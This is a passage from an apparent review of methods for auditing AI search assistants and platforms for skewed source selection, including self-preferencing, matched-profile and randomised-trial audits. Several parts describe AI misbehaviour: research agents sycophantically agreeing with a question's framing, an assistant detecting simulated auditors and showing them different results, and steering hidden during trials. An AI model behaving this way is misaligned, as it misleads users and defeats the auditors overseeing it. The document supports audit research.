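These results suggest that the method is too noisy for judging a single answer. After weighting, the two documents from a typical public-agent run carried about as much information as 1.7 equally weighted ones. The corrected estimate misclassified the pool (as for, against or neutral) in 31% of those runs, compared with 49% for the plain average. An auditor with a pool of twenty documents would do better to read all twenty.

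### Why the correction hides a change in search policy

Suppose a provider updates its assistant, which used to pick documents without regard to which side they favored and now picks one favoring A four times out of five. The average score of what users read rises from 0 to 0.6. An auditor who applies the correction to both versions will get zero for each, on average, because both results estimate the average score of the same pool.

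Xiao and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If an estimate recovers the pool average under every search policy, its average value is the same under any two policies, so it can't measure how much a change of policy altered what the assistant read. A provider could truthfully announce that the corrected scores were the same before and after an update, but that wouldn't show whether the update had made the assistant's reading more one-sided.

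To measure the effect of a policy, the auditor has to change the policy and run the search again. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 runs on 200 medical questions with two models. Either the agent or the software picked the documents, with the software picking at random, and the search either stopped when the agent chose or always ran for ten steps. They ran each of the four combinations three times per question and model. With the length fixed, the difference between the agent's picks and random ones is the effect of selection. This effect was much more repeatable than the effect of letting the agent decide when to stop.

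The researchers then checked whether differences between corrected estimates could have revealed the same effect. The rank correlation between these differences and the effect was only 0.27 for one model and 0.24 for the other, where 1 means identical rankings of the questions. When later queries could not depend on what the agent had read, the correlations were close to zero.

Comparing an agent's picks with random ones isolates the agent's own choices better than any other test described so far. But random picks ignore relevance, so an agent that picks the most useful studies will also differ from them. Few outsiders can run the test, because it requires replacing part of the system.

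### Audits that see only the answer

Most outsiders have black-box access, meaning they can send queries and read answers but can't see the system's code, instructions or logs. They don't know which documents the assistant rejected, so they have to look for skew in the answer and its citations.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 168 questions on debated topics to AI search engines and research agents. A language model labelled each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral towards the view the question implied, and the researchers counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for that view and one against. In August 2025, the share of one-sided answers from research agents ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 94.8% for Copilot's Think Deeper mode.

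Chance can't explain rates this high. If an assistant drew five documents blindly from our evenly split pool, only about 3% of its answers would be entirely on one side. The wording of the questions is a likelier explanation. One question, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", asks for the arguments on one side. The researchers found that GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to opposite framings of the same debate, agreeing with the question each time. They read this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. We would expect an assistant steering people towards one view to lean the same way under both framings. Wording also affects ordinary search engines. Poudel and Weninger (2026) found in *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* that ideologically loaded queries made the bias in search results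 worse.

The yes-or-no measure also counts an answer as balanced if it has 140 statements for one side and only one for the other. GPT-5's deep research answers averaged 142 statements, nearly four times as many as Copilot's, so they had many more chances to include a contrary one. Some of the gap between the two systems may come from length alone. The automated judge's labels add further uncertainty. On other tasks, its correlation with human annotators was 0.72 for how confident an answer sounded and 0.62 for whether a source supported a statement.

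In a larger audit of sources, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. The AI engines linked to an average of 4.3 pages per answer, and the traditional ones to 10.3. Of all the web domains in the results, 37% appeared only in AI answers and 38% in both AI and traditional results.

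The researchers also looked up the political leaning of the cited sites in Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that rates news outlets. All eight engines, including Google and Bing, leaned left on average. Far-left outlets made up 6.4% of the rated sites that Gemini cited. When the researchers averaged the ratings within each answer, Grok was the least neutral, with only 16% of its answers averaging exactly zero.

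Comparisons of whole answers are unfair to assistants that cite few documents. If an assistant picks four documents at random from a large, evenly split pool, all four will be on the same side 12.5% of the time. With ten documents, this happens only 0.2% of the time. An assistant that cites four documents will look more one-sided than one that cites ten, even if neither has any preference. Auditors can avoid this by comparing each assistant with random draws of the same number of documents.

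An outlet's politics is also a poor guide to what a particular page supports, especially when the question isn't political, such as one about mattresses. Google is not a neutral baseline either. A domain that appears only in AI answers may come from a better query, a different index or a hidden preference, and counting domains doesn't show which. Zhang and colleagues chose to study only the links that users see, and suggest that future audits examine the whole retrieval process. Often there were no links to study, since 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website.

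### Whether ownership predicts rank

Economists have worked on the problem of relevance for years because some platforms sell their own products alongside other companies'. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own products above "similar" ones from third parties, a practice known as self-preferencing. An auditor testing for this has to decide which products count as similar.

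The usual test is a regression that predicts a product's rank from whether the platform owns it and from its price, reviews, delivery time and other relevant features. If ownership still predicts a better rank with the other features held fixed, the auditor reports self-preferencing. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2023) describes five steps: measure how prominently the platform shows each offer, list the features that might affect prominence, define self-preferencing for the case at hand, decide which features may legitimately count, and estimate whether ownership still matters after accounting for the legitimate ones.

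Researchers applied the test to more than a million daily observations from Amazon's German, French and British sites. In one study, they asked whether a product became more visible in search when Amazon, rather than another company, was its default seller. They found a significant advantage in only one of eight samples, French bestsellers, where it was 4.9%. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would be positive by chance about a third of the time. In another study, Amazon's own-brand products were 46% to 50% less visible than comparable brands from other sellers.

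Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In over 8 million search results, Amazon's own products ranked 24 positions higher on average than others with the same basic features. The two studies measured prominence differently and controlled for different features, so both regressions may be correct. An auditor who ran only one of them could have accused Amazon or cleared it, depending on which one they chose.

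### How unmeasured quality misleads the test

Suppose two mattresses cost the same and have the same reviews, but buyers return 2% of the platform's own model and 10% of its rival's. The platform knows the return rates and ranks its own model higher, as a fair ranking should. An auditor who doesn't have the return rates will attribute the whole difference in ranking to ownership. If the platform's mattress were instead the one with more returns, ranking the two equally would be unfair to the rival but would look fair to the auditor.

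Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, simulated this problem using markets of 50 products, where the platform knew two features of each product and the auditor knew only one. They varied how strongly the hidden feature correlated with ownership and how much the platform favoured its own products. The regression gave the right answer (favouritism, the reverse, or neither) 78% of the time, but only 13% of the time when there was no favouritism. The platform's products had an average rank of 14 both in a market with strong favouritism and in a fair market where they were better.

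A before-and-after comparison avoids part of this problem, because the quality of thousands of products doesn't change overnight. Waldfogel found that the advantage of Amazon's own products fell from 30 positions to 20 shortly after the EU named Amazon a "gatekeeper" under the new law in September 2023, while other major brands stayed where they were. This is good evidence that Amazon changed how it treated its own products, but it doesn't show whether the remaining 20-position advantage reflects quality or favouritism.

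Reimers and Waldfogel recommend a different test, based on outcomes. If a platform ranks all products by how well they will sell, its own products and other companies' should sell about equally well at the same rank. If its own products in third place sell less than other companies' products in third place, the platform has ranked its own too high. The auditor doesn't have to measure every feature, because sales already reflect quality. In the simulation this test was right 98% of the time, and when it was wrong, it had missed a small bias.

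The researchers ran both tests on real data. Expedia doesn't own hotels and Spotify doesn't produce music, so they tested Expedia for bias towards hotel chains and Spotify for bias towards major record labels, which hold substantial stakes in the company.

| Group tested | Rank, given measured features | Outcome at the same rank |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own e-books | 24% better | 50% fewer sales |
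| Chain hotels on Expedia | About 0.6 places worse | 0.8 points more likely to get a booking |
| Major-label songs on Spotify | 1.2 places better | 44% more streams |

For Amazon, both tests point to favouritism, and for Expedia, both point to a small bias against chains. For Spotify, the results conflict. The regression suggests that Spotify favours the major labels, but major-label songs get more streams than others at the same rank, which suggests that Spotify ranks them too low. Reimers and Waldfogel present these results mainly as illustrations. The e-book sales, for instance, are estimated from sales rankings and may be less accurate for Amazon's own titles.

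The outcome test assumes that rank has the same effect on sales for both groups and that the platform doesn't promote its own products in some other way. This is a particular weakness for assistants, because they also describe what they recommend. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, persuasive wording roughly tripled the share of people who chose a promoted book. If an assistant praises its provider's mattress, the mattress will sell well for its rank, and the test will indicate that it should have been ranked even higher.

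Removing the measured advantage doesn't necessarily help users. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) used a browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from some shoppers and modeled demand from what people chose. They simulated moving Amazon's brands down to the ranks predicted by the products' visible features. In the simulation, shoppers were slightly worse off because some of them valued these brands more than the features suggested.

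*The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (Haupt, 2026) defines self-preferencing in a way that allows for such preferences. Ownership may affect a product's rank only through an accurate prediction of how likely the user is to want it. Suppose a provider predicts that 8% of users would buy its own mattress if it came first, and that 6% would buy the rival's. It may put its own first if trials that vary the placement confirm both figures. Once the auditor accounts for these predictions and the competing offers, ownership should make no further difference to rank. A provider that inflated the prediction for its own product would fail the accuracy check.

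Haupt applies the same definition to AI agents, which can favour their provider when they choose which shops to consider, which pages to open and what to put in the basket. To use it for documents, an auditor would replace ownership with the side a document supports, and sales with a measure of how much the document helped the user. Help is much harder to measure than sales, because a user who has read five documents for A and none for B may well rate all five as helpful.

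## Comparing matched queries and simulated users

Another way to audit an assistant is to ask it the same question from two profiles that differ in a single attribute, such as age, location or a note in the assistant's memory. The auditor doesn't need to know what is in the candidate pool or which mattress is better, because the pool is the same for both profiles. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant must be responding to the attribute.

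Treating users differently may be reasonable. Someone in Seville needs a cooler mattress than someone in Oslo, and an assistant that knows where its users live should allow for this. A matched comparison detects differences in treatment, but the auditor has to judge separately whether those differences serve the user.

### Identical profiles and the noise floor

Suppose an auditor sets up two profiles, one with a stored note that the user earns a lot and the other with a note that the user earns little. The auditor asks "Should I get A or B?" from both, and on average the answers share 40% of their sources. Some of the 60-point difference is noise, because even identical profiles wouldn't get identical answers. To measure that noise, the auditor can add a copy of the first profile. If the two copies share only 60% of their sources, noise accounts for 40 points of the difference and income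 for the other 20.

Hannak and colleagues applied this design to web search in 2013, using identical control accounts to measure the noise in Google's results. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) reports that Hannak's team varied age, gender, location and browsing history, and that only the last two had a significant effect.

Ulloa and colleagues also describe how to reduce noise. Their simulated users all start each search in the same minute, so breaking news can't change the results for only some of them. Each browser deletes its cookies and history after every query. Several machines with different IP addresses run the same search, which exposes variation from causes the auditor doesn't know about. An auditor of assistants can take the same precautions, but should also use fresh accounts, because an assistant may store memory of a user in the account rather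 than the browser.

Language models add far more noise than a search engine. They choose their words partly at random, and a small change in the first query can change the rest of the search. One agent in Sharma and Suchdev's test produced reports that shared only 5% of their sources. Overlap is a poor measure for an agent like that, because it can't fall much further. The average evidence score works better, since two answers can cite entirely different pages and still favour A equally.

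Even so, an auditor learns very little from one pair of answers. If an assistant draws five documents at random from a pool of ten for A and ten for B, then 72% of the time two identical profiles will get different numbers of documents for A, and 28% of the time the numbers will differ by at least two. The auditor has to repeat the question and compare averages, and an assistant whose answers vary twice as much requires four times as many repetitions for the same precision.

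### A test for two feeds

How large must a difference be before an auditor takes it seriously? Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose a test that needs only black-box access. They designed it for social media feeds, but an auditor could apply it to any list of items, including the documents an assistant cites. Two profiles fail the test if

(θ − θ′)ᵀ I(θ) (θ − θ′) ≥ (2/m) × χ²(1 − ε)

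Here θ and θ′ are the characteristics of the two feeds, as estimated from their items, and m is the number of items in each feed. I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the characteristics can be estimated from a feed of this kind, and ε is the false-alarm rate the auditor will accept. The last term comes from a standard statistical table and is 3.84 for a single characteristic and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

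With one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a document favours A, θ is the share p of items that have the feature, and the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)). Suppose 60% of the documents shown to one profile favour A, compared with 50% for the other. The left side is then 0.1² / (0.6 × 0.4), or 0.042, regardless of feed length, while the threshold falls as the feeds get longer.

| Items per feed | Left side | Threshold | Result |
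|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.077 | Pass |
| 200 | 0.042 | 0.038 | Fail |

An assistant with a ten-point gap passes the test with 100 items but fails it with 200, so an auditor who hears that an assistant passed should ask how many items the test used.

Few answers cite 200 sources, so an auditor of assistants would have to combine citations from many answers, for example 40 answers with five documents each. But the test assumes that the system draws every item independently. An assistant's early findings influence its later queries, so the documents in one answer tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, all five documents in an answer always favour the same side. The 200 documents then carry only as much information as 40, and the test would wrongly fail about 43% of assistants that treat both profiles alike, instead of 5%. Treating each answer as a single item avoids this,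 but takes many more answers.

Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 pairs of profiles, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and fails the assistant when any pair fails, an assistant that treats everyone alike has a 64% chance of failing. Setting the rate for each pair at 0.25% keeps the overall rate to 5%. But profiles with observed shares of 60% and 50% would then pass unless each had about 440 items.

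### What a pass guarantees

Cen and Shah wanted a guarantee about people's decisions, even though the auditor never observes any. They call a system "decision-robust" if nobody could confidently tell, from the decisions of two otherwise identical users, that the system had treated them as different people. They argue that an attribute can affect these decisions only through the content each user sees, so if the best possible test can't tell the two feeds apart, no test on the resulting decisions can either.

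They also consider the most gullible possible user, one who "hangs on every word" and believes exactly what the feed implies. They reason that if the two feeds would leave even this user with nearly the same beliefs, stubborn or distracted users are safe as well.

This guarantee is limited because it applies to one pair of feeds at a time. Suppose a system shows documents favouring A at an underlying rate of 60% to rich users and 50% to poor ones, and each user reads 100 documents and buys A if more than half of them favour it. Rich users will buy A 97% of the time and poor users 46% of the time, but about seven in ten pairs of feeds would pass the test. The theorem still holds, because one purchase by each user isn't enough to establish with 95% confidence that the system treated them differently. The difference would be clear over a thousand users.

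The theorem also limits only the false-alarm rate. For a single characteristic and very long feeds, the test is as powerful as any unbiased test can be, but even the most powerful test may miss a great deal when the feeds are short. The auditor must also choose which characteristics to measure. An auditor who records only whether each document favours A won't notice that one profile gets laboratory tests and the other gets advertisements.

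The test cannot detect differences in the order of documents because it treats them as independent draws from one distribution. Two profiles can therefore pass even if one is shown every document for A first and the other is shown every document for B first.

Variety in a feed also makes the test easier to pass. With 100 items per feed, two feeds with shares of 60% and 50% pass, but two with shares of 90% and 80% fail, because the share in a lopsided feed can be estimated more precisely. Cen and Shah welcome this, since it gives platforms a reason to mix viewpoints. It could also help a provider hide its influence. When the characteristic is a score rather than a yes-or-no feature, the provider can keep the same shift in the average and add more extreme items on both sides until the test no longer detects the shift.

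### Election questions and a houseplant

Hagar's experiment with stored notes about the user is a good example of a matched audit. It used TRACE, a framework that runs a model inside software the researcher controls and changes one component at a time. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 midterm elections under ten conditions, with ten repetitions of each combination, for 3,000 trials.

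Each question had its own fixed set of ten search results: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one containing misinformation or a conspiracy claim. The software shuffled the results before each repetition but gave both members of a matched pair the same order. One of the nine notes was a placebo, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk", to check whether the mere presence of a note would change the answers. On average, it had no detectable effect.

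Hagar used a randomisation test to separate real effects from noise. If a note makes no difference, the labels "note" and "no note" are interchangeable within each pair of answers. A computer swapped the labels at random 100,000 times and recalculated the average difference each time. An observed difference larger than nearly all the shuffled ones is unlikely to be due to chance.

The table shows how some of the notes changed the political balance of the first three cited sources. The balance runs from -1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning).

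| Stored note | Change in balance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| User is a Republican | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
| User distrusts mainstream media | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| User is a Democrat | -0.035 | -0.072 to 0.002 |
| User is a college professor | -0.04 | -0.074 to -0.001 |
| User is a real estate broker | -0.03 | -0.07 to 0.01 |

A change of 0.125 is like swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about one of every five answers. The note about a Democrat had a significant effect compared with the note about a houseplant, but not compared with no note. Whether an effect this close to the noise level is significant can depend on the choice of control.

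The last two notes tested whether models guess a user's politics from their occupation. American professors are mostly Democrats and real estate brokers mostly Republicans, but neither note had a significant effect. Changing only the stated party isn't enough for an auditor worried about this kind of guessing, because the assistant may infer a party from other details that both profiles share.

Averages over the six models also hid large differences. The note about distrust led Claude Opus 5.5 to cite a misinformation article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%, while the three OpenAI models never cited one. The note that named a preferred publisher also affected the two companies' models differently. Claude models cited about seven of the ten results anyway, so the preferred one mainly moved up the list, whereas the OpenAI models cited about three. When the note named a right-leaning publisher,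 GPT-6 Luna had that publisher among its first three sources in 58% of answers, up from 8%.

Because the search results never changed, these effects must come from the models' choices rather than from the search engine. For the same reason, the experiment couldn't detect whether a note changes the queries an assistant sends. The models also ran in Hagar's software rather than in ChatGPT or Claude, whose instructions and memory systems may strengthen or weaken the effects.

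### Simulated users with their own tastes

A commercial product learns from what a user clicks, so an auditor who wants to test it realistically needs simulated users that behave like particular people. Older simulated users followed simple scripts. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, instead had the language model GPT-4o act out 14 personas on the social network X. They wrote the personas from census data and a survey of political types. For each post, the model decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

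The researchers ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days from the US election of November 2024 and recorded over 200,000 post views. Each persona had 80 accounts in four equal groups. One group displayed the persona's own details, and the other three each changed one detail visible to X (age, gender or location). The model's instructions stayed the same whether an account looked 25 or 55 to the platform. Real users can't provide this comparison, because people of different ages also click on different things.

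Averaged over all personas, these changes had very little effect. The researchers measured how much more of each kind of content appeared in the algorithmic feed than in a chronological one. Of 18 effects, two were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Among 252 effects on individual personas, however, 26 were significant, where chance alone would produce about 13. Joint tests for all six kinds of content rejected the hypothesis that the changes affected no one. The same change apparently increased a type of content for some personas and reduced it for others, so the effects cancelled out on average. An assistant could likewise steer young men and older women towards A, and young women and older men towards B, and an auditor who looked only at the average effect of age or gender would find nothing. With 20 accounts per group,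 though, the experiment was too small to identify which personas X treated differently.

A lack of effect is also hard to interpret in this design. X could get each simulated user's age from the birth date on the account, but it had to infer gender from the display name and location from the internet address. If it never made those inferences, it had no basis for treating those groups differently. All the accounts were new, so X may have relied on profile details more or less than it does for established users. The researchers added delays and varied the times of day so that X would not detect and suspend the accounts. An assistant that recognised simulated users could show them different results from those it shows real users.

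### Steering that treats everyone alike

A matched comparison can't detect a skew that is the same for every user. Suppose an assistant shows every user four documents for A and one for B. The skew is 0.6 for rich and poor, young and old, so the difference between any two profiles is zero. An assistant that steers everyone equally towards its provider's mattress would pass every test described so far in this section.

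The X experiment is a real example of equal treatment. Its algorithmic feed had 22.3% more right-leaning posts than the chronological feed for left-leaning personas, and 24.5% more for right-leaning ones. An auditor who compared only the two groups would find no significant difference in this respect. Morosini and colleagues could detect the increase only because they had a chronological feed to compare with.

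In Hagar's experiment, all six models favoured left-leaning publishers in their first three citations when given no note, with an average balance between -0.10 and -0.36. This lean can be detected only by comparing the citations with the search results, which contained equal numbers of articles from left- and right-leaning publishers. It may have an innocent cause, such as better articles on one side.

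*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes this kind of comparison as a general remedy. It uses nearly the same test as before, but replaces the second profile with a baseline feed, which is what the same user would see without the platform's filtering. The baseline could be a chronological list of posts from accounts the user follows, but the paper's default is a random draw from everything the user has agreed to see, which excludes advertisements and suggested posts. The auditor requests both feeds for a simulated user, and the platform fails if they differ too much.

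### Who defines the baseline

The result depends on who chooses the baseline. Cen and colleagues argue against having lawmakers set one standard for everybody, such as requiring that half of each user's election news lean left and half lean right. In the United States, such a rule would probably conflict with free-speech protections and with Section 230, a law under which platforms are not the publishers of what their users post. It would also move the power to define acceptable content from companies to politicians, leaving users with no more say than before. A baseline built from each user's own choices avoids both problems.

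They concede that people don't always choose well. If someone follows mostly conspiracy theorists, the baseline will be full of conspiracy theories, so a platform that shows more of them will pass. They therefore recommend their approach as one rule among several.

Another weakness of their proposal is that it lets the company under suspicion supply the standard for judging it. They assume that the platform gives the auditor access to the baseline algorithm as well as the real one, and describe this as a small extra burden. A chronological feed is simple enough for outsiders to check, but a provider that calculates a complicated baseline could build the same skew into both algorithms. They also note that a platform can run the test itself on a given set of simulated users to make sure it passes, so an auditor should keep the choice of simulated users secret.

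Assistants pose a harder problem because their users don't follow anyone. Someone who asks about mattresses has never approved a list of mattress reviewers. The nearest equivalent may be an ordinary search using the user's own words, but the baseline would then include the search engine's biases. A random sample from a pool that the auditor compiled is more independent but ignores relevance. Users could also name the sources they trust, though this would suit political news better than mattresses, because few people have a preferred mattress reviewer.

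### Four yardsticks for an election

An audit of search engines before the 2024 elections shows how much the choice of baseline matters. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) sent simulated users to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo before the European Parliament and US presidential elections. The users searched from five European countries and 15 American counties with neutral queries such as "european parliament parties". The researchers collected 4,358 pages of results and counted how often the links and headlines mentioned each party, its politicians or its political family.

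They then compared these counts with several baselines, since neutrality could mean equal attention for every political family or attention in proportion to votes, polls or press coverage. In the European results, Google mentioned the radical right far more than any of these would predict. The radical right's share of mentions was 32 percentage points above its previous election result, 30 points above its standing in polls and 17 points above its share of media coverage. Using newspaper coverage instead of polls as the baseline therefore removes nearly half of the apparent skew.

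A baseline of equal shares favours tiny parties, one based on past election results favours parties that are already large, and one based on media coverage carries over any skew in the media. The finding about Google is convincing partly because it holds under all of these baselines. Google's results in Germany and Austria were exceptions to the finding, which fits with the mostly neutral German results that Schultheiß and colleagues found.

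The American part of the audit also shows what a comparison of matched profiles can miss. Users in Republican and Democratic counties saw the two parties mentioned at similar rates, so comparing locations would have revealed no notable difference. But in both kinds of county, the search engines mentioned Republicans slightly more often than an equal split would give. On questions about election issues, 83% of Google's mentions concerned topics that matter more to Republican voters. The figure fell to 62% when the researchers left out the economy, which nearly everyone cares about.

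The researchers collected much less evidence on chatbots, only 205 answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. ChatGPT overrepresented the radical right relative to polls and past results, but not relative to media coverage, so whether it was biased depends on the baseline. The version of ChatGPT they tested had no web access, so its answers reflect what it learned in training rather than how it retrieves documents. Both chatbots are also two years out of date.

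The researchers counted mentions without measuring tone, so a headline attacking a radical-right party counted the same as one praising it. They also couldn't determine the cause of the skew. Radical-right parties may attract more searches and clicks, or may be better at getting pages to rank, without anybody at Google intending to help them.

### Reversing the evidence instead of the user

Auditors can also keep the user fixed and vary the evidence. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, tested how far a one-sided set of documents moves a model's recommendation. This measures the susceptibility of models, not of people, but if a search engine or a seller slants what an assistant reads, a susceptible assistant will pass that slant on to its user.

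Usman had a model write 100 short posts about remote work, with equal numbers for and against at each level of strength and each tone from calm to inflammatory. The first experiment tested the effect of a selection's content separately from that of its order. Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, read 50 posts and then advised a company on where its staff should work. After a balanced selection or one in favour of remote work, it recommended mostly remote work in all 50 trials. After a selection in favour of the office, it recommended a hybrid policy in 34 of 50. When Usman kept the same balanced posts and changed only their order, the recommendations barely changed. A second model, Gemma 4, recommended the hybrid policy in all 300 trials, whatever the posts' content or order.

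This agrees with Xiao and Yu's results for models that received all the evidence at the start. Usman's models read every post, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of order on an assistant that can stop early.

The main experiment asked whether a cheap test can predict the result of an expensive one. Each model made six decisions after reading five posts in favour of the office, and again after reading five in favour of remote work. Usman scored a decision 0 for the office, 1 for a compromise and 2 for remote work, and subtracted the average score after the remote-work posts from the average after the office posts. A result of -1 means that the evidence moved the decision by one full step in the expected direction. The models then did the same with 45 different posts on each occasion, ten of them neutral. These are some of the results for models that played no part in developing the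 method:

| Model and decision | Effect of 5 posts | Effect of 45 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4, where staff work | -0.95 | -1.00 |
| LFM2.5, how to judge performance | -0.45 | -0.60 |
| Apertus, how to organise teams | -0.05 | -0.35 |
| LFM2.5, whether to invest in offices | 0.20 | -0.30 |

Across 18 combinations of model and decision, the rank correlation between the short and long tests was 0.855. Thirteen combinations shifted by at least 0.2 in the long test. The short test flagged nine of these, missed four, and raised no false alarms, although it got the direction wrong for one of the nine (the last row of the table). A model that fails the short test is therefore very likely to be susceptible, but one that passes may be too.

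Warning the model may do little to reduce the influence of selected documents. Usman told seven models that an untrusted system had chosen the documents and might have overrepresented one side. The average effect of the evidence fell by only 0.025, which could be chance.

Stronger models were less affected by the 45 posts. In three OpenAI agents based on GPT-5.6, no effect was statistically significant. The largest was still -0.40, on how to judge performance, and with 20 repetitions per condition the experiment could have missed moderate effects. All the documents were synthetic and concerned one subject, on which a compromise is easy to recommend. To find out whether one-sided reviews would sway an assistant's advice on mattresses or pensions, an auditor would have to build mirrored documents on those subjects and rerun the test.

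## Randomised tests on real users

The audits described so far measure what an assistant shows or how a model responds to evidence, but none involves observing a person make a decision. A large skew in what an assistant shows people (exposure) may have little effect on what they believe or do (influence), because people can ignore what they see, distrust it or look elsewhere.

Suppose 1,000 people ask about mattresses and the assistant shows each of them five documents favouring A. Perhaps 600 read the answer with any care, 200 of those are still undecided, and 30 buy A instead of B because of the answer. The assistant has changed only 3% of the decisions, but the skew is 1, the largest possible, and would be 1 even if nobody had read the answer.

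### From documents shown to decisions

Each step between a document and a decision leaves different traces, and most audits record only the earliest ones.

| Step | What an auditor has to record | Audits that observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents shown | Answers, citations and their order | Comparisons with the pool, matched queries, simulated users |
| Documents read | Clicks and time spent on pages | Browser logs, lists that mix two rankings |
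| Beliefs | Opinions before and after | Randomised trials with surveys |
| Decisions | Purchases, votes, sign-ups | Randomised trials that follow users to the decision |

In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) compared the links Google showed people with the links they chose. The study covered 102,114 search results for 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 for 418 people in 2020, according to Northeastern Global News. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* reports that people's party was only weakly and inconsistently related to how much partisan and unreliable news Google showed them. Party was more consistently related to how much of this news they clicked on in the results, and most consistently to how much they visited online overall. An auditor who had only their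 browsing histories might have blamed Google for a slant that came mostly from the users. The researchers did not change the rankings, so the study can't show what the same people would have read if Google had shown them different results.

Reading is harder to observe when an AI answer appears above the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. A user who clicks nothing may have read the overview closely or skipped it.

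Researchers can reach very different conclusions depending on whether they count a displayed answer as read or count only clicks. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial in which *The Washington Post* added AI answers to its site search for a random share of 37,561 readers. When displayed answers counted as reading, 37% of readers without AI answers and 55% of those with them read something on the most widely read topics. When only opened articles counted, the figures were 36.9% and 35.1%, so the whole increase came from answers that appeared on the screen.

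### Replacing the selection for some users

A randomised trial can measure influence without observing every step in between. To test an assistant this way, an auditor would do the following:

1. Recruit users who agree that the documents behind their answers may change for a while.
2. Write down in advance what the alternative selection will be, such as five documents drawn at random from the relevant ones in the pool, and which decision to compare.
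3. Have a computer assign each user at random to the assistant's own selection or the alternative. It should assign users rather than questions, because what someone reads on Monday can affect what they decide on Tuesday.
4. Prepare both selections for every question but show only one, so that both groups wait equally long.
5. Record what people chose and compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other.

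Suppose each group has 500 users, and 60% buy mattress A with the assistant's own selection, compared with 52% with the alternative. The assistant's selection has raised purchases of A by 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 14 points. A narrower interval would require more users.

The comparison should include people who ignored the documents. An answer's content can affect whether people read it, so leaving out those who didn't would create differences between the groups that randomisation was meant to even out. If 40% of users looked at the documents, and the swap could not have affected anyone else, an overall effect of 8 points means an effect of 8/0.4, or 20 points, on those who looked.

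The auditor doesn't have to score any evidence or know which mattress is better. But if the alternative used as a baseline also favours A, the trial will understate the assistant's influence.

With an assistant, the auditor has to swap the retrieved sources before the model writes its answer, because changing only the links under a finished answer would leave most users reading the same text.

### Trials run by the provider

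Providers can make such changes easily because they control the software. During the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of academics changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports on 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Facebook moved all content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feeds of half of these users. On a typical day, users in the control group saw 267 posts, including 143 from like-minded sources, and treated users saw 255, including 92 from like-minded sources.

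None of the eight preregistered measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The measure closest to a decision, which combined vote choice with opinions of the candidates, was the least precise. Treated users were more likely to react to or comment on the like-minded posts they did see, and the researchers concluded that people seek out congenial material. Engagement could also have risen because only the most appealing posts stayed near the top.

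In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that this raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. Political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly over three months. Someone auditing exposure would have reported a large change in both trials.

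Meta's involvement and the timing of the trials both drew criticism. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, the professor the project appointed to observe it, as saying that Meta set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, though he also called the studies rigorous. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, objected that by the autumn of 2020 Meta had already introduced some of its most aggressive measures against extreme posts, many of which it withdrew after the election (Stars and Stripes, 2023). The control group's feed was therefore not Facebook's usual one. The provider of an assistant could likewise pass a trial by suspending its steering until the trial ended.

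### Trials with a browser extension

Researchers can also change a feed without the provider's help by having volunteers install a browser extension. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title. Whenever a participant loaded the feed, the extension intercepted about 35 posts and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model scored the political posts for eight kinds of content, such as hostility towards the other party or support for political violence. The server then returned the posts in a new order. This took about three seconds for everyone, including the control groups.

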